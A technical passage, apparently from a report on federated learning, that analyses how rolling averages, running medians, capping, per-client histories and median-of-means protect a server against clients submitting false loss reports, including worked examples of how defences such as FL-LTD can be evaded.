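If one client adds A to its honest loss in a single round, that round's mean rises by A/n. The rolling average is then higher by A/(nW) for W rounds, until that round leaves the window. The exponential average rises by λA/n, and this excess is multiplied by 1 − λ in each later round.

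In the example with nine evaluators, the client with an honest loss of 1.20 had to report more than 3.45 to push one round's mean above the rollback threshold of 1.25. If the honest mean stays at 1.00 in every round and the server compares a five-round rolling average with the same threshold, the client has to add more than 0.25 × 9 × 5 = 11.25 in one round, so it must report more than 12.45. A genuine loss that large would mean the model gave the right answer a probability of about four in a million, so even a crude plausibility check would catch it. Against the exponential average with λ = 1/3, a report of just over 7.95 is enough, because the newest round has a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/5.

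Averaging spreads the effect of a false report over time without reducing the total. The total excess over all rounds is A/n for both averages, the same as with no averaging. A report that pushes the five-round average past the threshold therefore keeps it there for five rounds. The server may then discard five models instead of one, unless it clears its history after a rollback.

Averaging over rounds gives less protection in the first few rounds. The rolling average divides by fewer than W rounds until its window fills. If the server starts the exponential average at the first round's mean, a false report in that round has its full effect of A/n. The server can avoid this by starting from a target value or from the average of preliminary data, as Montana State's notes recommend, provided those data contain no false reports.

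### Repeated and unlimited false reports

If the client adds A in r of the last W rounds, the rolling average rises by rA/(nW). When r = W, the rise is A/n, the same as without smoothing. If the client adds A in r consecutive rounds, the exponential average rises by (1 − (1 − λ)^r)A/n, which approaches A/n as r grows. Both averages delay the effect of a persistent false report but don't reduce its eventual size.

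Smoothing doesn't help against a report of unlimited size either, because the client can multiply A by W. A single false report can still move either average arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is no better than the plain mean's.

The table shows the value that the client's false reports must exceed to cause a false rollback, depending on how many rounds in a row it sends them.

| Rounds in a row | Rolling average, W = 5 | Exponential average, λ = 1/3 | Running median, W = 5 |
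|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.45 | 7.95 | impossible |
| 2 | 6.83 | 5.25 | impossible |
| 3 | 4.95 | 4.40 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 4.01 | 4.00 | 3.45 |
| 5 | 3.45 | 3.79 | 3.45 |

More generally, if m dishonest clients can each add at most A to their reports, and do so in r of the last W rounds, the rolling average moves by at most mrA/(nW). The server is safe from a false rollback as long as this bound is smaller than its margin. A rolling average therefore resists fabrication when the false reports are limited in size and occur in only some of the rounds, but otherwise it only reduces noise.

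A client can under-report its loss only down to 0. After the 40% deterioration in the earlier example, one client reporting 0 in a single round could hide the damage from a server using that round's mean. If the server averages five equally damaged rounds, the client has to report 0 in all five to hide the damage. Reporting 0 in only four leaves the average at 1.251, just above the threshold.

In a large federation, different dishonest clients turn up in different rounds, so a single client's persistence matters less than the share of dishonest clients. If that share is ε and each dishonest client adds A to its report, a long rolling average settles at εA above the honest mean. With nine evaluators per round, 10% dishonest clients and A = 2, it takes at least two false reports to push a round's mean over the threshold. This happens in 23% of rounds, while a long rolling average settles at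 1.20, below the threshold. With A = 3, one false report is enough, so 61% of rounds cross the threshold, and the long rolling average settles at 1.30, which keeps it above the threshold almost always. Averaging over rounds removes the random variation in how many dishonest clients are drawn but leaves the average bias, which may or may not be large enough to cross the threshold.

### Running medians

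The median resists false reports across rounds for the same reason that it does across clients. If fewer than half of the means in the window contain a false report, the running median lies between the lowest and the highest honest mean. A five-round window can therefore withstand two corrupted rounds, whatever the size of the false reports. For example, if the honest means are 1.02, 0.97, 1.00, 1.03 and 0.99, the running median is 1.00. If false reports make the second and third means enormous, the median rises only to 1.03.

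In *Generalized Hampel Filters*, Pearson, Neuvo and colleagues (2016) credit the running median to the statistician John Tukey, in 1974. They write that in an otherwise constant series, a running median with a window of 2K + 1 values removes any burst of at most K values but preserves a lasting step from one level to another.

*Smoothing Before Estimating Uncertainty, Scaling, and Intermittency*, a paper on heart-rate signals, gives a short series that shows both the strength and the limit of a running median. The series is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and its running median over three values is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The median removes the isolated 1 near the start, which a rolling average would have spread into three values of 1/3. It also removes the isolated 0 near the end. If a 1 stands for a round with a false report, false rounds are the majority by the end of the series, and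 the median removes the honest round as an outlier.

For the same reason, the running median does worse than the rolling average against a moderate lie lasting three or four rounds out of five. With three corrupted rounds, a report just over 3.45 moves the running median past the threshold, while the rolling average requires one over 4.95.

*Filtering without recursion and some of its uses in financial economics* (2026) points out that a window of two rounds offers no protection, because the median of two values is their average. Three rounds is the shortest useful window, and a window of four withstands no more corrupted rounds than a window of three.

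A bigger problem arises when the server takes a mean within each round, because one dishonest evaluator can then corrupt the round. With nine evaluators per round, most rounds contain a false report once more than 7.4% of clients are dishonest, and with 100 evaluators the threshold falls to 0.7%. A running median of means therefore helps against rare faults and occasional attacks, but in a large federation with even a few permanently dishonest clients it is hardly better than the means it summarises. The remedy is to use a robust summary within each round as well, such as a median across clients.

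### Noise when everybody is honest

Both methods reduce the noise in honest reports. If the server draws fresh evaluators each round, a five-round rolling average reduces a single-round standard error of 0.04 to about 0.018, and a five-round running median reduces it to 0.021 if the noise is normally distributed. The gain is smaller if the same clients report every round, because a client with difficult data has a high loss each time, which averaging over rounds does not remove.

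Khodak, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, tested whether less noise leads to better decisions. They trained models with many different settings in parallel and at intervals kept only the best fraction, ranked by the average loss that the current round's clients reported. An unlucky draw of difficult clients could eliminate a good candidate, so they also tried including earlier rounds, either weighted equally or discounted by a factor of 0.5 per round of age (in effect an exponential average with λ = 0.5). On two standard image datasets, neither version gave significantly different results from using the latest round alone. This may be because the older losses belong to earlier versions of the model. The experiment had no dishonest clients, so its results apply only to noise.

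*Does median filtering truly preserve edges better than linear filtering?* (2009) showed that running medians have a large advantage over running averages at sudden jumps only when the noise is much smaller than the jump. When the noise is about as large as the jump, the two have similar worst-case errors. Engineers often prefer running medians because they are supposed to remove noise while keeping jumps sharp, but this is not true in general. For performance reports, the better reason to use a running median is that it resists short bursts of false values.

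The running median also distorts honest values that vary from round to round. Pearson and colleagues study a gentler variant, the Hampel filter, which replaces a value with the median only if the two differ by more than t times a robust measure of spread. They tested it on 420 simulated points with eight isolated spikes, using a window of eleven points. Values of t between about 3 and 6.5 removed the spikes with the least error, and every version with t of at least 1 had a lower mean absolute error than the ordinary running median. Their windows included points on both sides of each value, but a server judging the newest round can compare it only with earlier rounds.

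### Limiting each new value

Another way to deal with reports whose values have no limit is to cap each value before it enters the average. *Robust Factorization of Real-world Tensor Streams with Patterns, Missing Values, and Outliers* (2021) describes such a method by Gelper and colleagues for exponential smoothing. The previous average serves as a forecast of the next value. If the new value differs from the forecast by more than k times the typical forecast error (usually k = 2), the method moves it to that limit.

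With a typical error of 0.04 and λ = 1/3, one round can then move the average by at most 0.027, however large the false report. But the next round's limit is measured from the shifted average. False reports that reach the limit every round move the average past the margin of 0.25 in ten rounds, or sooner if the estimate of the typical error grows.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed this kind of drift in network intrusion detectors. Their detector accepts a new data point if it lies within a fixed radius of the average of earlier points, and then updates the average. The attacker places every point exactly on the edge of this region. If the update is an exponential average with λ = 1/W, the average moves by i/W radii after i false points, without limit. If the detector starts with W honest points and weights all points equally, the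 average moves by at most ln(1 + i/W) radii. Shifting it by three radii then takes about 19W false points instead of 3W, but a detector that gives old points so much weight can hardly follow real change.

The attacker achieves much less if honest points keep arriving. Suppose that a share ν of the points is false and that the centre has moved by D radii. The false points pull it outwards with a strength of ν, and the honest ones pull it back with a strength of (1 − ν)D. The two balance at

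D = ν/(1 − ν),

which is the most the centre can move on average. With 5% false points, that is about a twentieth of the radius. The result assumes that the detector goes on accepting every honest point even after the centre has moved.

The server can also base the limit on the other clients' scores. *Oort* (2020) describes a system that tends to select clients with high losses for training. To guard against clients that deliberately report arbitrarily high losses, it caps each client's score, for instance at the 95th percentile. The cap works only while fewer than 5% of the scores are both false and high, because beyond that the attacker can raise the cap itself.

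### Comparing a client with its own past

Besides combining all clients' reports, the server can keep a separate history for each client if it knows who sent each report. These histories can reveal false reports too small to notice in one round. Suppose that a client's honest loss fluctuates by about 0.10 from round to round and that the client always adds another 0.10. In a single round, the addition looks like ordinary noise. Over 25 rounds, the client's average fluctuates by only about 0.02, a fifth of the added amount.

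*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a related result for model updates. If the server combines updates without tracking each client's earlier ones, attackers can hide small distortions in the normal variation among honest updates and cause an error that persists however long training lasts. The remedy is to average each client's updates over time before comparing clients. The proof that this works assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same source and that the same clients are dishonest throughout. When data are skewed, an honest client may also have a persistently high loss, so a client's history can show that it differs from the others without showing whether it is dishonest or has unusual data.

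The second assumption can fail too. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, consider clients that switch between honest and dishonest behaviour. Using a long history then does harm, because a client's old misbehaviour still counts after it has turned honest. They compare how much history several methods use in a run of T rounds. One uses all of it, while others use windows of the order of T^(5/8) or √T. Their own method needs only about log T rounds on average. For T = 3,000 and ignoring constants, these windows come to 3,000, 150, 55 and 8 rounds. Their method tolerates up to the order of √T switches with almost no slowdown in training.

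*FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020) subtracts each client's previous loss from its current one when weighing clients' interests against each other, so a client gains nothing by adding the same amount to its reported loss in every round.

### FL-LTD: watching for unusual changes in loss

FL-LTD, the defence by Bhaskar and colleagues that gives less weight to clients with unusual loss histories, relies entirely on such changes. In round t, each client sends its update and its average training loss, ℓ_t. The server then does the following for every client.

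1. It computes the relative change since the previous round, Δ_t = |ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}|/(ℓ_{t−1} + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
2. It flags the client if Δ_t is above an upper threshold, which may indicate manipulation. It also flags the client if Δ_t is below a lower threshold while the loss is still above a set minimum, which may indicate that the client isn't really training.
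3. It sets a counter to M when it flags the client, and otherwise lowers the counter by one until it reaches zero.
4. It gives the client's update a reduced weight while the counter is above zero and a weight of 1 otherwise, and then averages the updates with these weights.

The paper gives no values for the settings, so this example uses thresholds of 1% and 50%, M = 3 and a reduced weight of 0.2. A client reports losses of 1.20, 1.15, 3.45, 1.10, 1.05, 1.00 and 0.96. The server flags the client in the third round because the jump to 3.45 is a change of 200%, and flags it again in the fourth because the drop to 1.10 is a change of 68%. The counter then falls from 3 to 2, 1 and 0, and the client regains its full weight in the seventh round. In rounds three to six, it has 4.8% of the total weight in a federation of five instead of 20%.

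In relative terms, a loss can rise by any amount but fall by at most 100%, so a server with an upper threshold above 100% would never detect a sudden drop when it happened.

#### The test

In the five-client experiment with handwritten digits, FL-LTD reached a final accuracy of 0.84 and plain FedAvg reached 0.41. False losses alone should not produce this gap, because FedAvg ignores them. If the attacker's update was honest, FL-LTD lost useful training by reducing that update's weight, and should have done no better than FedAvg and perhaps slightly worse.

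False losses can do this much damage with other training methods. Agnostic federated learning, an example from Hu and colleagues, always tries to improve the worst client's loss, so a client that inflates its loss can take over the whole training process. This weakness is milder in q-FedAvg, a compromise between that method and FedAvg. But Bhaskar and colleagues name standard FedAvg as their baseline. A corrupted update would also explain the gap, and their general description of attackers includes clients that manipulate their training. In their account of the experiment, however, the attacker alters its reported loss and does not directly modify gradients.

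The results lack two comparisons that would have helped. A run without an attacker would have shown how well FedAvg performs on this skewed data, and runs with a median or trimmed mean of the updates would have shown whether using loss histories improves on simpler defences.

#### Ways around it

With the settings above, a dishonest client can raise its reported loss by 10% every round and stay between the thresholds, so the server never flags it. A reported loss that starts at 1.20 passes 3.45 after 12 rounds, which is enough to trigger a false rollback in a server that uses the mean of nine reports. Kloft and Laskov's limit on drift does not apply here, because it depends on honest values pulling the average back, and a client supplies every value in its own history.

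FL-LTD does not use the size of the loss, so a client cannot gain weight by exaggerating it. An attacker does better to send a poisoned update with a made-up loss that falls smoothly, which keeps the attacker's weight at 1. If the poisoned update then damages the model enough to raise every honest loss by 60%, the server flags all four honest clients. Their weights drop to 0.2 each, and the attacker's share of the total weight rises from 20% to 56%, just when the honest clients' updates could repair the damage.

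The method also needs clients that return often. In the experiment, all five clients took part in every round, so a previous loss was always available. If a server picks 300 of ten million phones at random each round, each phone takes part about once every 33,000 rounds. Google trained its keyboard model for only 3,000 rounds.

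## Using both: the order of median and average

A server can take a median across clients to limit what a minority of them can do in one round, and average over several rounds to reduce noise. The order of these steps matters, because taking the median first and averaging first can give different results and fail against different attacks. The order would not matter if both steps were plain averages and the same clients reported in every round.

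### Taking the median first

The simplest combination has two steps.

1. In every round, the server takes the median of the evaluators' reports.
2. It averages the medians of the last W rounds.

Taking the median of each round's reports and then averaging the medians over several rounds limits the effect of a persistent false report, which a plain rolling average does not do. In the nine-evaluator example, if the honest losses stay the same, the one dishonest client can only move each round's median between 0.96 and 1.00. A ten-round average of these medians stays in that range too, no matter what the client reports or for how long. When every client is honest and each round uses new evaluators, averaging ten medians also reduces the standard error from about 0.05 to 0.016. The server doesn't need to know who sent which report.

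The weak point is a round in which dishonest clients happen to make up most of the evaluators. If a share ε of a large population is dishonest and the server draws nine evaluators, the probability of this is

P = Σ C(9, j) εʲ(1 − ε)⁹⁻ʲ, summed over j = 5 to 9,

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j clients out of nine.

| Dishonest clients | Rounds with a dishonest majority | Ten-round windows with at least one such round | Five-round windows with at least three |
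|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09% | 0.9% | almost none |
| 20% | 2.0% | 18% | 0.007% |
| 30% | 9.9% | 65% | 0.8% |

In such a round, the dishonest clients control the median. If the honest loss is 1.00 and they all report 100, the ten-round average rises by 9.9, about forty times the rollback margin of 0.25, and stays elevated for ten rounds. With 20% dishonest clients, the average would be elevated like this almost a fifth of the time.

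The second step therefore needs its own protection. If every report is capped at 1.79, one bad round adds only 0.08 to the ten-round average, and about three bad rounds in the same window use up the margin. Alternatively, the server can replace the average over rounds with a running median. A five-round window then fails only when at least three of its rounds have dishonest majorities, which is rare, as the last column of the table shows.

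Drawing more evaluators also helps. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, work out how many clients a server must sample to avoid a dishonest majority throughout training. (Byzantine is the field's word for participants that may send anything at all.) For a run of T rounds and an accepted failure probability of q, it is enough to sample

⌈ln(4T/q)/D⌉ + 2 clients, where D = −½ ln(4ε(1 − ε)).

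For 3,000 rounds and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives 30 evaluators if 10% of clients are dishonest, 65 if 20% are, and 163 if 30% are. It somewhat overestimates the number needed, since an exact calculation for the 10% case gives 21. In an experiment with model updates, 30 of 150 clients were malicious and training lasted 500 rounds. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round, while the formula gives 57 for this case.

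The draw matters less in a small federation, because there are few dishonest clients to pick. If the server draws nine of twelve clients each round, as in FPP, four dishonest clients can never form a majority of those drawn. Five dishonest clients, though a minority of the twelve, form a majority in the 16% of rounds when all five are drawn.

### Keeping the last report of absent clients

A server that can identify its clients across rounds can prevent dishonest majorities without sampling more clients. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) proposes storing the last value from every client. In each round, the server applies the robust rule to new values from the sampled clients and stored values from all the others. If 20% of all clients are dishonest, 20% of the values the rule combines are always false, even when most of the clients sampled that round are dishonest.

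Otsuka and colleagues tested this on updates from 25 clients, five of them dishonest. In the harder tests, each client had a 10% chance of taking part in any given round, so dishonest clients would have outnumbered honest ones in about 7% of rounds. FedAvg and a related method collapsed during the first pass over the data, even with a robust rule in place of the average. The version with stored values kept training and reached the highest final accuracy in most settings. It did badly with some robust rules, which the researchers attributed to those rules' lower breakdown points.

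Their method needs a lot of memory because the server stores a full set of parameters for each client. For performance reports, it would store only one number per client. However, stored reports describe older versions of the model. If the server draws nine of 100 clients each round, an absent client's stored report is on average about ten rounds old, so the median lags behind the current model. Otsuka and colleagues also shrink stored updates towards zero as they age. This would not work for losses, because shrinking a loss towards zero would make the model look better than it is.

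### Averaging each client's reports first

With the opposite order, the server keeps a history for each client.

1. It averages each client's last W reports.
2. It takes the median of these averages across clients.

The gain comes from narrowing the honest spread before the median. Honest losses differ for two reasons. Some clients always have harder data than others, and each client's loss also fluctuates from round to round, for instance because it measures the model on different examples each time. Suppose that the lasting differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the fluctuations one of 0.2, that all clients in a large federation report every round, and that the same 20% are dishonest throughout. In a single round, honest reports have a spread of

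√(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.224.

The median's worst shift with 20% false reports is 0.32 times the honest spread, or 0.071. If the server takes the median first, dishonest clients can shift every round's median by that amount in the same direction, so the average over rounds is also off by 0.071. If it first averages ten reports from each client, the spread of the honest averages is

√(0.1² + 0.2²/10) = 0.118,

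and the worst shift falls to 0.038.

Averaging over longer histories lowers the worst shift only slightly further. It removes only the fluctuations, so the shift cannot fall below the 0.032 that the lasting differences alone allow. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) analyses a stronger form of smoothing, which applies a second exponential average to each client's exponential average. This roughly halves the remaining noise variance when the weight of the newest value is small. In the example, it would lower the worst shift only from 0.038 to 0.035. If the two standard deviations were swapped, to 0.2 for lasting differences and 0.1 for fluctuations, ten rounds of averaging would lower the worst shift only from 0.071 to 0.065.

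#### The same argument for model updates

The result by Karimireddy and colleagues about servers that ignore clients' histories also applies to taking the median first. It covers every permutation-invariant method, meaning one whose result doesn't change when the clients' names are shuffled separately in each round. On some training problems, these methods leave an error proportional to the share of dishonest clients times the noise variance.

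An equivalent limit applies to reports. The earlier comparison of two indistinguishable federations shows that no summary of unnamed reports can guarantee an error below 0.071 in this example. If each report is labelled with its client's name, the honest clients' averages get closer together over time, which lowers that limit.

In Karimireddy and colleagues' method, each client sends its momentum, an exponential average of its own updates, and the server applies a robust rule to the momentums. They tested it on a classifier of small photographs with 25 clients, of which five were attackers in most tests and eleven in one. Momentum generally improved all five robust rules they tried.

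Their proof for the rule they recommend covers only cases where attackers are less than about 10% of clients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, extended the result to any share below one half for several other rules, including the median and the trimmed mean. In their experiments, a robust rule alone or momentum alone did poorly against some of the four attacks, and combining them worked best. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) uses the same order, with the server applying its robust rule to each client's own momentum.

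Farhadkhani and colleagues assume that all honest clients draw their data from the same source, which makes their momentums converge. When clients have skewed data, their reports also move closer together, but the lasting differences between the clients remain.

### What averaging by client requires

The server must be able to recognise each client from one round to the next, and the same clients must be dishonest throughout. Dorfman and colleagues construct an attack that violates the second condition with three clients, only one of which is dishonest at any time. If the newest value has a weight of α, a client's momentum takes about 1/α rounds to recover from false values. The attacker moves on to another client every 1/(3α) rounds, so none of the three ever recovers.

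A small example with reports shows the same effect. Three clients have honest losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and each reports 100 once.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Client's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 33.9 |
| Client B | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 34.0 |
| Client C | 1.1 | 1.1 | 100 | 34.1 |
| Round's median | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | |

Taking the median first gives an average of 1.07, while averaging by client first gives a median of 34.0. Averaging by client first would also fail in a larger federation if a different 5% of clients sent enormous reports each round. After ten rounds, half of the clients' averages would be false, even though no round had more than 5% false reports.

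The server can guard against isolated false reports by capping reports before it averages them, or by using a running median for each client instead of an average. With a window of nine rounds, the worst shift from permanently dishonest clients is about 0.041 with running medians, only slightly more than the 0.038 with averages.

Clients must also report often. To collect ten reports from each client at nine evaluators per round, a server needs about 13 rounds in a federation of twelve and 111 in a federation of 100. With millions of phones, it would never collect ten from each. Allouah and colleagues don't use histories at all because a typical federation samples each client too rarely. Irregular participation is a problem even in smaller federations, because two clients' averages may cover different rounds and so different versions of the model.

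Finally, fake accounts must be hard to create. Otherwise, an attacker can use each one for a single false report and then drop it, so that no account builds up a history. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. This is easy for a group of hospitals, but for consumer apps it depends on the platform. *Fake or Compromised?* describes large applications such as Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri as well protected against mass registration, but finds that apps built on third-party software may be exposed. An attacker can run many simulated Android phones on one machine.

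Where these conditions fail, taking the median first is the better choice, despite the larger shift that it allows.

### Taking the median of group averages

The server can also do some averaging within a single round, before it takes a median. Statisticians call this the median of means.

1. The server splits the evaluators at random into groups of B clients.
2. It averages the reports in each group.
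3. It takes the median of the group averages.

One false report can make its group's average arbitrarily large, so the method works only while fewer than half of the groups contain one. Suppose the server splits the nine evaluators into these three groups:

- 0.80, 1.04 and 1.20, with an average of 1.013
- 0.88, 1.00 and 1.12, with an average of 1.000
- 0.92, 0.96 and 1.08, with an average of 0.987

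The median of the averages is 1.00. If the client with the loss of 1.20 reports 100, its group's average becomes 33.9 and the median is still 1.00. If the client with the loss of 1.12 also reports 100, two of the three groups are corrupted and the median rises to 33.9, whereas the ordinary median of all nine losses would still be 1.00. Grouping therefore reduces the number of false reports the server can always withstand from four to one. Two dishonest clients land in different groups in 75% of random splits.

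Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) state in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that averaging values in groups of B reduces the variance between honest values by a factor of B, but may multiply the share of corrupted values by B. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that the variance falls by this factor only on average over random splits. In some rounds the split reduces it less, and attackers can do the most damage in those rounds.

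For normally distributed losses this is a bad bargain. If a share ε of reports is false, a random group is free of them with probability (1 − ε)ᴮ, and the worst shift becomes

(σ/√B) Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε)ᴮ)).

The table gives the result for 5% false reports.

| Clients per group | Groups with a false report | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary median) | 5% | 0.07σ |
| 2 | 10% | 0.10σ |
| 5 | 23% | 0.17σ |
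| 10 | 40% | 0.31σ |

Grouping hardly reduces the noise either. Three groups of three have an efficiency of 74%, compared with 67% for the median of nine, and with many groups the advantage disappears.

Grouping is useful when the honest losses are far from normal and the server wants their mean. Suppose half the clients have a loss of 0.5 and the other half a loss of 1.5. The mean is 1.00, but the median of an odd number of reports is always 0.5 or 1.5, depending on which loss more clients report. Averages of ten clients cluster around 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so their median is close to the mean. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi use a similar example to explain why medians of updates fail on skewed data even when every client is honest. They set the group size by dividing the share of corrupted values that the robust rule can withstand by the share of clients that are dishonest,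 so a server that expects fewer dishonest clients can use larger groups.

### Fed-MoM-UCB

*Federated Multi-Armed Bandits Under Byzantine Attacks* (Demirel, Yildirim and Tekin, 2022) applies the median of means to performance numbers instead of updates. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, trying to find the best one while losing as little as possible. In the paper's federated version, clients try the options and report the rewards. A server comparing several candidate models by their reported accuracy has much the same task.

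Each option has a true average reward. A client's own average for an option differs from the true average by a lasting amount, which varies across clients with a spread of σ_c. Single trials vary around the client's average with a spread of σ_r. The algorithm, Fed-MoM-UCB, runs in phases.

1. At the start, the server recruits all its clients and decides how many groups to form.
2. In each phase, it tells the clients which options remain and how many trials of each they should have completed by the end, a number s that grows from phase to phase.
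3. Each client reports its average reward for every remaining option.
4. The server splits the clients into groups at random, averages the reports in each group, and takes the median of the group averages for each option.
5. It drops every option whose median is at least 2E below the highest median, where E is a bound on the error of each median.
6. It stops when one option remains or when E is small enough.

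Clients average their own trials before the server groups them, so the method averages by client first and then takes a median of means.

#### The guarantee and its limit

The guarantee holds for any share ε of dishonest clients below one half, provided the server knows an upper bound on ε in advance. With high probability, the server keeps the best option and drops every option that is worse by more than a certain margin. The total reward lost on the dropped options grows only logarithmically with the number of trials.

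The margin follows from the error bound. If g is the number of groups per client, which must be greater than 2ε, then

E = 2(σ_r/√s + σ_c) √(ln 2 · (3g − 4ε)/(B(g − 2ε))).

More trials shrink the term with σ_r, but the term with σ_c remains. The number of clients does not appear in the formula because recruiting more clients also brings in more dishonest ones, so the server needs more groups to keep most groups honest, and B stays the same. With 20% dishonest clients, for example, a group can have at most two members. The server can reliably drop an option only if it is worse than the best by more than four times the remaining part of E.

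In the main experiment, σ_c was 0.01, yet this unavoidable margin was 0.139. Most of the margin appears to come from loose constants in the proof. Demirel and colleagues simulated normally distributed differences, for which 20% false reports can shift the median for one option by about 0.003 and the gap between two options by about 0.006.

#### The experiments

Demirel and colleagues simulated ten options with true rewards from 0.40 to 0.95 and compared Fed-MoM-UCB with Fed2-UCB, an earlier algorithm that takes plain averages and recruits new clients in every phase. They repeated each test 100 times.

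In the first test, 20% of clients reported rewards between 0 and 0.1 for the three best options and between 0.9 and 1 for the other seven. Fed2-UCB settled on a bad option, even though it recruited more than 1,200 clients in one version and more than 16,000 in another. Fed-MoM-UCB dropped all seven bad options with 89 clients. Recruiting more clients didn't help Fed2-UCB because the false reports raised a bad option's average above the best option's, and more clients only make the estimates of those averages more precise. The best option's average falls to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, while that of an option worth 0.75 rises to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.79.

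In the second test, dishonest clients lied only about the three best options. When 20% of clients were dishonest, Fed2-UCB still chose well and lost less reward than Fed-MoM-UCB, which took longer to stop because its error bound shrinks slowly. At 25%, only Fed2-UCB failed. By the same arithmetic, the best option's average is 0.77 with 20% dishonest clients, above the 0.75 of an honestly reported option, but falls to 0.725 with 25%.

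Both tests used groups of one client, so they show the advantage of an ordinary median over a mean but not the effect of grouping. Only the third test had larger groups. In that test, Demirel and colleagues compared three ways of setting the number of groups when 10% of clients were dishonest. The resulting federations had 123 clients in groups of two, 193 in groups of two, and 362 in groups of four. The proven margin was about 0.1 in each case, and larger federations lost more reward. Demirel and colleagues did not test groups of one, for which the formula gives a margin of about 0.12. For normally distributed differences like theirs, moving from single clients to pairs improves the proven margin but raises the median's actual worst shift from 0.14σ_c to 0.21σ_c.

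*Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a better theoretical case for grouping. It studies a related problem in which the reward depends on several features of each option, and it doesn't assume that honest values are symmetric. With a median over single clients, its bound on the lost reward grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms, where T is the number of steps. With a median of group averages, the growth ranges from √T when almost nobody is dishonest to T^(3/4) as the dishonest share approaches one half. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are 100 and 1,000 over 10,000 steps. However, to choose the groups, the server must know an upper bound on the share of dishonest clients, which the median over single clients does not require.

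## Telling real change from false reports

Suppose ten clients each report a loss of 1.0, and in the next round three of them report 3.0. The mean rises to 1.6, while the median stays at 1.0. If the three reports are false, using the median keeps them from distorting the server's estimate. But if they are true, the model has failed for three clients in ten, typically giving the right answer a probability of 5% instead of 37%, and the median doesn't reflect this.

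No rule that uses only the current reports can distinguish three false reports out of ten from three honest reports with the same values. The ten numbers are identical in both cases, so the rule must give the same result. If it ignores the false reports, it also ignores the honest ones. Waiting for more reports doesn't help either if the dishonest clients keep sending the same false values.

In a large federation, the formula for the median's worst shift therefore also shows how little the median moves when the model collapses for some honest clients. If it collapses for 30% of them, the median rises by 0.57σ, just as it would if 30% of reports were false. With the spread of 0.12 from the nine-client example, that is 0.07, far below the rollback margin of 0.25. The model would have to collapse for nearly 49% of clients before the median rose by that margin.

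Failures that affect only some clients are common. *DriftGuard* (Han, Wu and Varghese, 2026) gives the example of traffic cameras, where a change in weather or light affects some junctions and not others. The server uses the devices' reported accuracies to decide when to retrain the model. If it retrains whenever one device falls below a threshold, it retrains constantly, but if it waits until a large fraction of devices have fallen below it, the affected ones do badly for a long time. Han and colleagues are concerned with how much computation retraining takes. Dishonest devices give the server a second reason to wait, which also leaves the affected devices doing badly for longer.

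Other signals are just as ambiguous. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) proposes comparing the parameters of the clients' models, and notes that a client may diverge because it is attacking, its labels are wrong or its data have changed. FL-LTD, the defence that tracks each client's loss history, treats a sudden jump as a sign of manipulation. With the settings used earlier, an honest client whose loss jumped from 1.0 to 3.0 would lose most of its weight for at least three rounds. If its loss then stayed near 3.0, the stagnation test would flag it again, even though its update is the one that could help the model adapt to the new conditions. Bhaskar and colleagues describe no change in the honest clients' data during their experiment, so the accuracy of 0.84 doesn't show how well FL-LTD handles this case.

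### Detection delay

When every honest client's performance worsens at once, the median loss for that round rises immediately, and any delay in the alarm comes from combining rounds. The table gives the round in which the alarm goes off, counting the first bad round as round 1. It assumes a normal loss of 1.00, an alarm above 1.25, no noise and no false reports.

| Rise in every loss | Latest round's median | Rolling average, W = 5 | Exponential average, λ = 1/3 | Exponential average, λ = 0.2 | Running median, W = 5 |
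|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 200% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If the loss rises by J and the alarm is set h above normal, the rolling average needs more than Wh/J rounds to trigger it and the exponential average needs more than ln(1 − h/J)/ln(1 − λ). Both averages react faster to a worse failure. The five-round running median needs three rounds of raised loss, however bad the failure is, because the first two rounds of a real collapse look exactly like two rounds of enormous false reports, the same problem as with the ten clients but across rounds.

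Delay also affects which models the server can restore. If the alarm goes off in round 3, the server has already approved two damaged models, so it must keep at least the last three approved models to have an undamaged one.

### Window and threshold

That comparison slightly understates how well the averages can perform, because they contain less noise and could use a lower threshold. In the nine-client example, the median of one round has a standard error of about 0.05. A margin of 0.25 is five times that, so noise alone would cause a false alarm about once in 3.5 million rounds. A server could use a much smaller margin and detect smaller changes.

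Suppose it sets the alarm threshold at three standard errors above normal. A single round's median then crosses the threshold by chance about once in 740 rounds, or four times in a run of 3,000. Neighbouring rolling averages share most of their rounds, so their false alarms cluster and separate ones are rarer. The table shows how long rolling averages of the medians take to cross their thresholds, again ignoring noise after the change.

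| Window | Threshold above normal | Loss rises by 0.06 | By 0.10 | By 0.20 | By 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.150 | only by chance | only by chance | 1 | 1 |
| 5 rounds | 0.067 | only by chance | 4 | 2 | 1 |
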